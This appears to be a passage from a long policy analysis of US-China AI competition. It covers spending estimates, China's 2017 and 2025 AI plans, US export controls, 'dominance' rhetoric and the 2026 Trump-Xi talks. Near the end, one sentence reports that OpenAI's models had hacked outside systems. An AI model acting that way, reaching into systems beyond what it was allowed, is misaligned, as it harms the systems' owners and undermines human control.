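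Allen found both confidence and anxiety about China's position. A Tsinghua University study described AI as a race of "two giants", but counted only 977 top AI researchers in China, compared with 5,518 in the United States. Executives told Allen that China lacked widely used software platforms for building AI. The American ban on selling parts to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, had also shown how much China depended on foreign chips.

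Private conversations are useful evidence, but other researchers cannot check them, and officials who meet foreign analysts choose what to say. Allen also overstated the plan's military focus in one place. He wrote that it identified AI as a "historic opportunity" for leapfrogging in national security, meaning that China could skip a generation of weapons. He quoted the passage in a note, but with an ellipsis replacing words that include "serve economic and social development". In DigiChina's full translation, the sentence ends with leapfrog development for the nation as a whole. Allen may still have been right about the army's hopes, but his evidence came from the Norinco executive rather than the State Council. The executive told the same conference that AI would allow a leapfrog in military technology.

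### Tens of billions of dollars

Allen wrote that Chinese government spending on AI was undisclosed but "clearly in the tens of billions of dollars". He was counting national and local spending on both the 2017 plan and Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015. He cited two regional commitments of 100 billion yuan (about $14.7 billion) each, sourced to news reports about funds in Shanghai and Tianjin. Together they come to more than $29 billion, which seems enough to confirm his estimate.

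In a Chinese guidance fund, a government puts up a small part of the money and invites companies, banks and private investors to supply the rest. The fund then buys shares in businesses, usually over several years. The announced total is therefore a target that depends mostly on outside money, and the fund may never reach it. If Tianjin raised a third of its target and invested it over ten years, it would put about $500 million a year into companies, and only part of this would pay for research.

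Acharya and Arnold (2019), in the CSET paper *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, applied this reasoning to the whole country. They found 48 guidance funds that might plausibly invest in AI, with combined targets of $628 billion. Public reports suggested that such funds had raised no more than a third of their targets, or about $209 billion. A well-documented national chip fund, which invested faster than most, was investing about 20% of its capital a year. At that rate, the 48 funds might have invested $40 billion in 2018 across all the technologies they covered. Acharya and Arnold estimated that $2 billion to $8 billion of this went to AI businesses, and considered even that generous.

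Acharya and Arnold separately estimated government spending on AI research and development. China's finance ministry reported spending 436.7 billion yuan on research of all kinds in 2018, without saying how much went to AI. They looked at programmes that published descriptions of their projects. In the main fund for basic research, AI received between 1% and 3% of the money. For applied research, they examined calls for proposals that listed 594 projects. Only 22 explicitly mentioned AI or its methods, and 85 qualified under a looser standard that included robots and "smart" systems. They estimated AI's share of this spending at 3% to 10%. After adding a very rough figure for defence, they estimated a total of $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion.

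Acharya and Arnold rated the certainty of this range as very low and asked readers to treat it only as an order of magnitude. They had low to moderate confidence that the true figure was a few billion dollars, and more confidence in ruling out tens of billions a year for AI research. Allen did not say that he meant research or a single year, so their findings do not strictly refute him. But readers could easily take his sentence to mean annual research spending, and other commentators were comparing Chinese totals with American research budgets.

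In one such comparison, journalists set the same Tianjin fund's $15 billion against US federal research spending, as Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*. The $15 billion was not an annual figure or central government money, was not mainly for research, and had not yet been spent. Colvin and colleagues found only $138 million of Chinese civilian spending in 2018 that was partly comparable with the American figures. They called this a lower bound and thought that nobody could credibly estimate the national total from public records.

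A second example began in July 2018, when VeraLinn Jamieson, an American Air Force general, estimated that total spending on AI systems in China had been $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. She did not say that this was government money or that it was for research, and she did not publish her method. A year later, as Acharya and Arnold found, an article in The Hill compared the $70 billion forecast of total spending with the $4 billion that a single US department, the Pentagon, planned to spend on AI research.

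A House subcommittee made a similar mistake in a white paper on AI, which Will Hurd, a Republican, and Robin Kelly, a Democrat, published in September 2018. The Next Web (2018) thought the paper's common theme was desperation about keeping up with China. In June 2019 Jeffrey Ding testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that a claim in the paper about Chinese investment in AI rested on figures for research of every kind. Acharya and Arnold estimate from Chinese finance ministry data that the government spent between 11 and 37 times as much on all research in 2018 as on civilian AI research.

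All these errors overstated China's effort and strengthened the case for American spending. They were not necessarily dishonest. Chinese local officials announced huge sums to impress Beijing and attract investors, and some foreign analysts took the announcements at face value, as the officials intended.

The corrections have limits too. MIT Technology Review reported, based on CSET's estimates, that the United States might be outspending China on AI for defence, but the defence estimates were the weakest part of CSET's work because China's military research budget is secret. CSET later examined more than 18,300 published contracts from the Chinese armed forces and, according to the South China Morning Post, concluded that China's military could be spending as much on AI as the American military, or more. Private investment also gave some support to the alarm. Figures in Allen's study show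 that Chinese start-ups took 48% of the world's equity investment in AI in 2017 and American ones 38%, though by 2025 American companies were far ahead again.

### Reasons for concern

The plan contains much that a foreign defence official should take seriously. Its opening paragraph sets the aim of building a "first-mover advantage" in AI, and its goal for 2030 includes "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology", a more combative phrase than "world-leading". Commanding heights are high ground from which an army controls the land below, so one side's hold on them is a problem for the other. Chinese officials routinely use the phrase about industries, which weakens the military reading, but the image still suggests a contest, and Xi repeated it at the Politburo session.

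Schmidt's three lines also left out part of the timetable that would have strengthened his case. The State Council listed "national defense construction", along with medicine and agriculture, among the fields in which China would use AI widely by 2025, and listed it again for 2030. The section on civil-military integration called for all kinds of AI to become "quickly embedded in the field of national defense innovation". It also openly called for regular channels between universities, companies and the arms industry, so an American chip that went to a Chinese university could end up helping the army.

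Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, described AI as a high priority for civil-military fusion but noted that China still lagged behind the United States in cutting-edge research. She testified to the same commission as Ding, and her testimony, *Chinese Military Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (CNAS, 2019), argued that the Chinese armed forces hoped to surpass the American military. This alarm rested on Chinese military writing as well as the plan, so it did not depend on what "primary" meant. CNAS's *Testimony before the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* recommended taking China's ambitions "skeptically, but seriously", which was probably the best short advice Congress received.

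China's progress has also made the sceptics of 2017 look too relaxed in some respects. In 2019, The National Interest's *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?* cited a forecast by the Allen Institute for AI that China would overtake the United States in the most-cited half of AI papers that year and in the most-cited tenth in 2020. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of a 2025 House hearing on DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, one speaker took comfort in reports that DeepSeek had trained its models on the output of American ones, but warned against taking American leadership for granted. By spring 2026, Chinese models had nearly caught up with the best American ones.

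Schmidt's claim that China would be "better than us" by 2025 was therefore wrong both as a description of the plan and as a forecast, though not by much. The plan's own modest goal for that year was closer to what happened. An American who had prepared for a strong competitor because of Schmidt's summary would have been right to prepare, but mistaken about what the Chinese government had promised.

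### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the defence act for fiscal year 2019, and Schmidt became its chair. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the other commissioners, who included technology executives, academics and former officials. In an interim report in November 2019, the commission asked for more research money and a workforce trained in AI, as Fortune (2019) reported. It published its 756-page final report on March 1, 2021.

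The commissioners wrote that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to become the world's leader in AI within a decade "if current trends do not change", as quoted in ASIS's *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation*. They also wrote that "China's plans, resources, and progress should concern all Americans", according to The Washington Times (2021). Their argument was sounder than Schmidt's in 2017 because they treated China's plans as one piece of evidence among several and made their own forecast, with a condition attached. Some coverage omitted the condition, including The War Zone's *U.S. 'Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete' With China On AI* (2021), which said China "could likely soon" replace the United States as leader.

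The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Final Report* (2021) also departed from the commission chair's favourite comparison. Its executive summary states that the race for AI supremacy "is not like the space race to the moon", because AI is a field of many technologies rather than a single breakthrough. Creemers had made nearly the same point about the Chinese plan in 2017, calling it "not a moonshot". The commissioners still called AI a race that the United States "must win".

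Their recommendations covered most of the government:

- The armed forces and intelligence agencies were to be "AI-ready" by 2025, a goal that Digital Watch's *US National Security Commission on AI releases final report* places at the centre of the strategy.
- Intelligence agencies were to try to automate many tasks fully by 2030, and the government was to open an academy to train its own technologists, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*.
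- Washington was to spend billions of dollars more on AI research.
- The United States was to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips.

The goal for chips mattered most for what came next. The commissioners wanted the United States to stay two generations ahead of China, partly by moving faster and partly by slowing China down. They urged Washington to work with the Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the equipment for producing advanced chips, to limit what China could buy.

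### From the plan to policy

American officials often mentioned the 2017 plan when they argued for new policies, but most of the evidence does not show that the plan caused those policies. Showing that would require evidence such as drafting records or signs that officials changed course after reading the plan.

President Trump signed the order creating the American AI Initiative on February 11, 2019, nearly nineteen months after the State Council published its plan. In between, critics used China to embarrass the White House. *As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent*, a New York Times article, lists Chinese local governments' promises of $5 billion for AI and $2 billion for a technology park in Beijing, but reports that nobody knew how much China as a whole was spending. The timing suggests that this pressure had some effect. But the Obama administration had already set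 out a federal strategy for AI research in October 2016, and Trump's order does not name China. The plan was certainly an argument for the initiative, but no public record of the drafting shows that it was a cause.

The case that the plan caused larger defence budgets is weaker. The Pentagon planned to spend about $4 billion on AI research in fiscal year 2020, up from about $1.4 billion the year before, according to press counts that Acharya and Arnold cite. Some of the increase may reflect labelling, since they also note that AI spending is hard to identify even in American budget documents. The military's interest in AI predated the Chinese plan. Schmidt's board had already recommended an AI institute for the Pentagon, and Project Maven, which used AI to analyse surveillance video, had started in April 2017. The plan gave the military a reason to go faster. In a December 2019 CNAS report,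 Work used China's "intent to be the world leader in AI by 2030" to argue for American action, two years after he had compared the plan to Sputnik.

The chip controls of October 7, 2022 are the clearest case, because the government had to publish its reasons. The Commerce Department's export control office required licences to sell China advanced AI chips, equipment for making advanced chips, and many parts for supercomputers. By default, it would refuse most of the licences for AI chips. It also restricted the help Americans could give to Chinese factories that made logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres or below (smaller numbers mean a more advanced manufacturing process).

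The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), mentions the 2030 goal once in its introduction, where officials wrote that China "has announced its intent to become the world leader in AI by 2030". The bureau's press release of the same day, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), quotes an assistant secretary who said that China "seeks to become a world leader". The Chinese original is ambiguous between "a" and "the", and the bureau used both versions on the same day, five years after the plan came out.

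In the rest of the introduction, officials wrote that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. They also argued that civil-military fusion had made existing controls less effective, because an American supplier could no longer tell which chips would end up in weapons. Their argument does not depend on the sentence about 2030.

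The policy also had roots in 2015, when the Obama administration restricted chip sales to four Chinese supercomputing organizations that it linked to nuclear weapons work. The immediate change in 2022 was in American strategy. *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), a note by the law firm Covington, traces the rules to a speech three weeks earlier by Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, who wanted the United States to keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips.

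The 2030 goal was therefore a minor argument for the controls. It may have contributed indirectly by persuading people such as Schmidt and Work that China was a serious competitor, and so preparing Washington to accept drastic measures, but the published reasons cannot show this. There is better evidence that civil-military fusion mattered, because officials gave it as a reason for changing how the controls worked. The State Council endorsed fusion in the 2017 plan, but as an existing strategy to "deepen", so American officials would have known of it without the plan.

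The bureau also wrote that it would be against American interests for China to be able to make these advanced chips at home. In 2017, the State Council had listed high-end chips among China's weaknesses, so the controls targeted a gap that the plan was meant to close.

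## American leadership goals and how Beijing reads them

The United States has set AI leadership goals since 2017, and officials in Beijing have had to interpret them with evidence as poor as Washington had about China's. The latest of the main statements of these goals is *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, an executive order that President Trump signed on September 29, 2026.

| Date | Statement | Operative words |
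|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Trump's order on maintaining American leadership in AI | "sustain and enhance" America's "leadership position" |
| September 2022 | Speech by Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser | "as large of a lead as possible" |
| October 2024 | Biden's national security memorandum on AI | "lead the world's development of safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" |
| January 2025 | Trump's order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI | "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" |
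| July 2025 | *America's AI Action Plan* | "a race to achieve global dominance" |
| November 2025 | Trump's order creating the Genesis Mission | "a race for global technology dominance" |
| September 2026 | Trump's order on terminology | "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" |

### From leadership to dominance

In a 2019 executive order, Trump said the United States already led the world in AI research and use. He told federal agencies to favour AI research in their budgets, share more data with researchers and train workers. One sentence of the order called for both opening foreign markets to American AI companies and keeping critical AI technology from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations", aims that later conflicted.

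Sullivan thought a lead of a couple of generations was too small for "foundational" technologies such as advanced chips. At a conference of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank Schmidt had founded to continue the work of the national security commission, he said the United States had until then been content with such a lead in key technologies. In 2021, the commission had recommended roughly that lead as a minimum for chips. The chip controls that followed served his goal of a larger lead, because a lead also grows when the other country slows down.

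Biden's memorandum of October 2024 used milder language. He wanted the United States to lead in safe AI, to use AI for national security, and to help build international rules. But he warned that a government that moves too slowly "risks losing ground to strategic competitors".

Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Three days later he signed a replacement whose policy statement kept the verbs of his 2019 order, "sustain and enhance", but changed their object to "dominance". The Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, followed in July. It compared the contest to the space race, a comparison that Schmidt's commission had rejected in 2021. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on China's latest Five-Year Plan, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics singled out another American phrase, "unquestioned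 and unchallenged global technological dominance".

The Genesis Mission, which Trump put under the Department of Energy, is a programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI. New India Abroad's *Trump launches 'genesis mission' to drive AI-led US innovation* lists national laboratories, companies, universities and national security sites among the participants. According to TRT World's *Trump signs executive order creating 'Genesis Mission' AI initiative*, the order places the United States in a "decisive race". Trump compared the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. That was a strange comparison for a science programme, since the Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb, and foreign defence ministries were unlikely to overlook it.

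By 2026 Trump was treating the lead in AI as something the United States already had and might lose. On May 21 he called off the signing of an AI order at short notice because he didn't want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead", according to the newsletter binarybreakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). He signed a revised version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2. It opens with the statement that the United States "continues to lead the world" in AI.

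This leaves the American position rather unclear. In 2019 and 2026 Trump wrote that his country already led, while in 2025 his administration described a race to "achieve" dominance. A reader in Beijing could reasonably conclude that dominance meant more than the lead America already had. A race also ends, and some countries lose it, whereas leadership in the 2019 sense can last indefinitely while other countries do well.

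In the order of September 2026, Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "Artificial Intelligence", but he set no new goal. A client alert by the law firm Wiley, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), explains that the new term incorporates the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, so it includes spam filters.

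The change could lead to a serious misreading, because "superintelligence" already had a much narrower meaning among AI researchers. An American agency that announces a programme to promote Super Intelligence may only be buying chatbots for its staff. A foreign analyst who took the phrase in its older sense would think the agency was trying to build a machine that could outthink everyone.

### Two ideas of winning

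Under Biden, the goal was mostly to stay ahead of China by holding it back. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* attributes this partly to a belief among his officials that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance. If they were right, even a few months' lead could be decisive. Advanced chips were the easiest thing to withhold from China. The article cites Axios reporters who interviewed Biden's senior staff and concluded in January 2025 that all their decisions aimed to stop China "beating us to the AI punch".

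Biden's officials didn't describe their policy as containment. In an April 2023 speech, Sullivan said the chip controls were narrow and rejected the Chinese description of them as a "technology blockade". But the administration kept adding restrictions. In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, it issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups and capped the number of advanced chips most of them could buy. China was in the most restricted group.

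Trump's officials dropped that rule in May 2025, because many of them defined winning differently. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". A stack is the full set of products behind an AI service, from chips and data centres to models and applications. A second adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". If AGI is not imminent, market share becomes more important relative to a short lead in the best models.

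On the day he released the Action Plan, Trump signed an order to establish the American AI Exports Program, which HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders* describes as a way to extend the international reach of American AI. The government would help companies sell complete packages of chips, models and software abroad, so that other countries would depend less on technology from America's adversaries.

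Neither administration pursued only one of these ideas. The Action Plan also called for stricter enforcement of the chip controls and for closing gaps in the rules on chipmaking equipment. The Trump administration reversed its policy on selling chips to China during 2025. In April it required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. In July it agreed to grant the licences, and in December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 if the American government received a quarter of the money.

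A Chinese company might therefore have seen the US government block a chip in spring and offer it in summer. This makes it hard to attribute a single strategy to Washington, though Chinese commentators have often done so.

### Containment and "sci-tech hegemony"

Official Chinese criticism has been fairly consistent since the US export controls of October 2022. The day after their release, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its "sci-tech hegemony". In March 2023, Xi Jinping, who had rarely criticised the United States by name in public, told a group of Chinese political advisers that Western countries led by the United States were containing, encircling and suppressing China in every field.

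China put the complaint in general terms in its Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. In the text, the foreign ministry opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, as well as forming exclusive groups to stop other countries from developing AI. The ministry named no country, but the United States had tightened its chip controls the day before Xi spoke, and no other government had imposed comparable controls.

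Chinese officials have been equally suspicious of American offers to sell. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, explained the H20 decision on television by saying he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". The Financial Times reported the following month that senior Chinese leaders had found his remarks insulting, and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

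Arbel and Tokson's essay on the AI race lacks an example like this, in which one government changes its policy in response to the other's words. But Lutnick's words were probably not the only cause. Beijing already wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, and its internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over suspected security flaws in the H20. His remarks confirmed what Chinese officials feared and gave those who wanted to exclude Nvidia a good argument.

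*Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, publicly warned that AI could serve "cognitive warfare against China" and threaten its "political security". An official with Chen's concerns could find American AI exports as threatening as American restrictions. A foreign model that answers Chinese citizens' questions about politics is a problem for the Communist Party even if its developer only wants subscribers.

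### Two plans in one week

On July 26, 2025, three days after the US Action Plan came out, China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Its thirteen points include building digital infrastructure, supplying data, limiting AI's energy use, agreeing on technical standards and helping poorer countries develop their own abilities. The plan describes AI as a potential "international public good" and supports a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI at the United Nations.

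In one of the points, on safety, China called for governments to assess risks, test systems, share information about threats and prepare for emergencies. Premier Li Qiang opened the conference by warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He also proposed a world AI cooperation organization, which China wanted to host in Shanghai.

The Chinese plan was almost certainly not a reply to the Action Plan, despite the timing, since China holds the conference every July and much of the plan develops its 2023 initiative. Still, both governments were competing for the fourth kind of leadership, power over rules. The Action Plan directed American officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, and said Chinese companies were trying to shape standards for surveillance there. China prefers to work through the United Nations, where every country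 has a voice and Beijing can expect support from many developing countries, so its offer of openness was also a bid for that power.

American officials have kept rejecting that approach. On September 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, argued at the UN Security Council against new international structures for governing AI, according to Wiley. Treasury Secretary Bessent had earlier written that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. A Chinese official would find it hard to read that sentence as a statement about safety.

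The Action Plan's opening line, about racing for global dominance, may have hurt supporters of safety guardrails in China, whom many American safety advocates would like to see succeed. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the American think tank New America, was in Shanghai for the conference. At one meeting there, a Chinese participant said the line had made things very hard for those supporters, according to Transformer.

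A Chinese official who proposes a rule that delays new models would have to persuade colleagues who care more about catching up. Those colleagues can now point to the first sentence of an official American document and ask why China should slow down while the United States is racing. They could win the argument even if that sentence doesn't accurately describe American policy.

The report is weak evidence, though, because it comes from one unnamed person, relayed by an American visitor in an article arguing that the idea of a race has done harm. China also endorsed testing and risk assessment in its plan the same week, so the American line did not end official support for safety in principle. Any damage would more likely show in binding rules on developers, where a delay has consequences.

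A similar argument works in Washington. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri teaches law at Peking University and is affiliated with Yale, so the article doesn't represent an official Chinese view, but it covers both countries. Its American examples include Trump's order of January 2025 and Vice President Vance's speech in Paris the next month, which warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry. Abiri's strongest objection is that a lead in AI doesn't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so a government that abandons a safety rule to gain a few months may lose its lead and still be without the rule.

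### The slowdown debate of September 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow their development of the technology. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk expressed similar views. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, replied that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that the companies could regulate themselves. Scott Bessent thought AI labs should be accountable for what they create, but also that America had to stay ahead.

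An article in the Global Times, a Chinese tabloid that belongs to the Communist Party's main newspaper, presents both camps as trying to hold China back and protect American "technological hegemony", though an American reader would probably see two sides here. The Russian state outlet Sputnik republished the article as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026).

The newspaper quoted three experts. Ma Jihua, who follows the telecoms industry, said officials wanted to preserve hegemony, while companies talked about slowing down because they wanted to stop competitors from catching up. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the safety warnings a "face-saving excuse" for companies whose huge investments had not brought them an overwhelming advantage. Zhou Mi, who works at a research institute under China's commerce ministry, thought Americans assumed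 that a country that got ahead would push them down because that is what they would do in its place.

Their best evidence was Amodei's letter. He had also urged Washington to strengthen controls on chip exports to China and to crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another. He was therefore asking American companies to agree to slow down while asking his government to slow Chinese companies by law. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China refused to slow down too. Amodei has been sincerely worried about safety for years, but it is understandable that a reader in Beijing would notice that his proposals were supposed to leave the United States ahead.

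The foreign ministry was more restrained. Its spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound AI governance, and called for open development that benefits everyone. He did not accuse the United States of containment in the remarks the newspaper printed. The Global Times is usually more combative than Chinese diplomats, so its articles are a better guide to the arguments circulating in China than to government policy.

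### The talks between Trump and Xi

On September 24, three days after Guo spoke, Trump received Xi at the White House for their second summit of the year. Officials from the two governments had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The September summit produced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about serious incidents, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither government explained what would count as an incident or what it would have to tell the other, though some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes that the leaders left the competition over technology unresolved.

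The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This was a small diplomatic success for Trump, but it makes the misreading described earlier more likely, because officials in a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" could be discussing anything from a faulty chatbot to the end of human control.

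American accounts of the summit didn't match. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, as saying there were "no specific new AI developments". But the White House published a fact sheet late on September 25 that listed the dialogue and the channel. Trump said he would leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to remain "under human control". A week later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down the cooperation his own officials were arranging.

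In November, before a third meeting between the two leaders, in Shenzhen, Bessent again presented the talks as useful. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release while continuing to compete for the lead.

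### One purpose or several

Much of the Chinese reading is right. Sullivan openly asked for the largest possible lead in chips, and Biden's staff told reporters they were trying to stop China from getting there first. Trump's administration wrote "dominance" into official policy, and nearly everyone quoted in the American debate, including Amodei, wanted the United States to stay ahead. Chinese officials who expect the next administration to want the same thing are probably right.

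Beijing is mistaken when it treats this shared wish as a shared plan. Nvidia called the export controls "misguided" and lobbied to sell more chips in China, while Anthropic lobbied for tighter controls, so the two companies were not following a common strategy of containment. David Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own, nearly the opposite of what Biden's officials believed. The outcome of that argument determines what Chinese companies can buy, so the disagreement matters to Beijing too.

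Li's explanation of the safety warnings also leaves out events in the United States. OpenAI's models had hacked outside systems, and on September 29 the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months earlier (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). American companies and politicians would have had reason to argue about safety that month even if China had had no AI industry.

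Trump responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed that same day. The one-page document, which Trump called "morally binding", commits the companies to "four layers of controls and auditing". The signatories disagreed with the White House about what it meant. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The accord asked American companies to police themselves and does not appear to include a plan to contain China.

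The administration has trouble acting as one even on small matters. In December 2026, some agencies were still using the term "AI" more than two months after Trump ordered them to stop, according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). Trump had said that anyone who didn't use the new term was "the enemy". In October he also created a four-person "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Its job is to coordinate Washington's work on AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI* (2026). The government would have less need for such a body if it had a single strategy.

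Jervis observed that people see other governments as more centralized than they are, and this applies to American and Chinese views of each other. Ding warned Americans in 2018 not to make this mistake about China. The Global Times made it about the United States, and Zhou came close to it while accusing Americans of projecting. The mistake is also common among Americans. VandeHei sums up "the U.S. thinking" as the belief that the first nation to reach true superintelligence wins everything, although David Sacks had defined winning by whose technology the world uses. Chorzempa found that China's Five-Year Plan also uses military metaphors and refers to "fierce international competition", so a Chinese complaint about American zero-sum language would apply to China too.

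The larger weakness of the containment reading is that it can explain almost any American policy. On this reading, Washington withholds chips to block China and sells them to make China dependent. American companies are pursuing hegemony when they race ahead and trying to freeze China in second place when they propose to slow down. Some of these explanations are correct, as Lutnick's remark shows, but officials who rely on a theory that fits every outcome cannot tell when it is wrong.

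The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described would be modest evidence that Washington wants more than to hold China back. Better safety tests could help Chinese developers release more reliable models and compete more strongly. A government that only wanted to hold China back would have little reason to share them, especially if it had to do so again with each new generation of models. A hotline is much weaker evidence, because a government would give up almost nothing by setting one up and would find it just as useful if it were trying to win.

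## China's AI plans of 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, a month after the White House published its Action Plan, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its broadest AI policy since 2017. The policy, known as the AI+ initiative, aims to spread AI through industry, services and government. *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) gives provinces and ministries instructions for six fields: science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and international cooperation. Its targets with deadlines are mostly about how widely people use AI.

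| Year | Use of new smart devices and AI agents | Wider goal |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Above 70% | "Broad and deep integration" of AI with the six fields |
| 2030 | Above 90% | The AI economy as "a major growth pole" |
| 2035 | No figure | A "new intelligent economy and smart society" |

An AI agent is software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The State Council wants agents in finance, law, logistics and trade, and in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill. It also wants virtual teachers, health assistants for everyone, farm robots, and AI that offers "emotional comfort and companionship". Universities are to consider giving course credit for contributions to open-source projects, whose code or models anyone may use and adapt.

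The 2017 plan set yuan targets for the AI industry, but this time the State Council asked only for rapid growth. None of the goals with target dates mentions general AI or a world ranking.

### What the 70% and 90% measure

Both figures refer to "new generation smart terminal devices" and "intelligent agents". Elsewhere in the document, the State Council lists the devices: connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home products and wearables.

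The plan does not specify whether the 90% is a share of people, households, companies or devices sold. If it means people who own an AI-equipped device, phone makers could meet the target by putting an assistant on every new handset, without changing how a steelworks operates. If it means companies that use agents in their work, the target is much harder to meet. The United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney also found no guidance on how officials will measure penetration. It still took the plan seriously, because an earlier industrial plan had expanded Chinese manufacturing despite mixed results in aviation and chips.

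Foreign summaries have interpreted the 2027 figure in different ways. Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy* took it to mean that over 70% of people in China would use these tools daily, and compared the pace with the spread of mobile payments between 2015 and 2018. SESEC's *China Officially Released “AI+” Action Plan*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, referred to adoption of "AI applications such as intelligent terminals and agents". This wording is slightly broader than the English translation of the policy, but it does not specify what the percentage is a share of. The Chinese government's English website carried China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025), which kept the phrase "penetration rate" without defining it.

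The claim that 90% of China's economy will run on AI by 2030 goes well beyond all of these. Economists usually measure an economy by its output, and the State Council set no target for the share of output that depends on AI. A restaurant owner with an AI phone might count towards the 90% even though nearly all the restaurant's income comes from cooking.

The vague definition will also make success hard to judge. If Beijing announces in 2027 that it has passed 70%, the figure will not be comparable with Microsoft's estimates of AI use in other countries, because Chinese officials could count people who bought a smartwatch.

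### AI in the 15th Five-Year Plan

The National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved the 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026. Five-Year Plans guide the whole government, and provinces and ministries then write their own more detailed plans. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, a translation from a project on Chinese legal reform, has three chapters on digital technology that build on AI+. They cover the supply of computing power, algorithms and data; the use of AI; and regulation.

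The plan calls for national clusters of data centres and a system to monitor and schedule computing across the country. It also orders feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" clusters. In DigiChina's expert forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains that local governments had raced to build data centres to meet regional targets, often without checking whether anyone needed them or whether the grid could power them. Many state companies also kept their own small installations. She cites figures that put China's cloud utilization rate at about 28%, against roughly 60% in the United States. A shared network is meant to send work to idle machines so the country can do more with the chips it has.

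The plan calls for domestic high-performance AI processors, better memory, more advanced manufacturing and the software that makes Chinese chips usable. It sets no numerical targets for chip speed or production. Paul Triolo thought the aim had moved from catching up in one manufacturing process to strengthening everything around it, including software and data.

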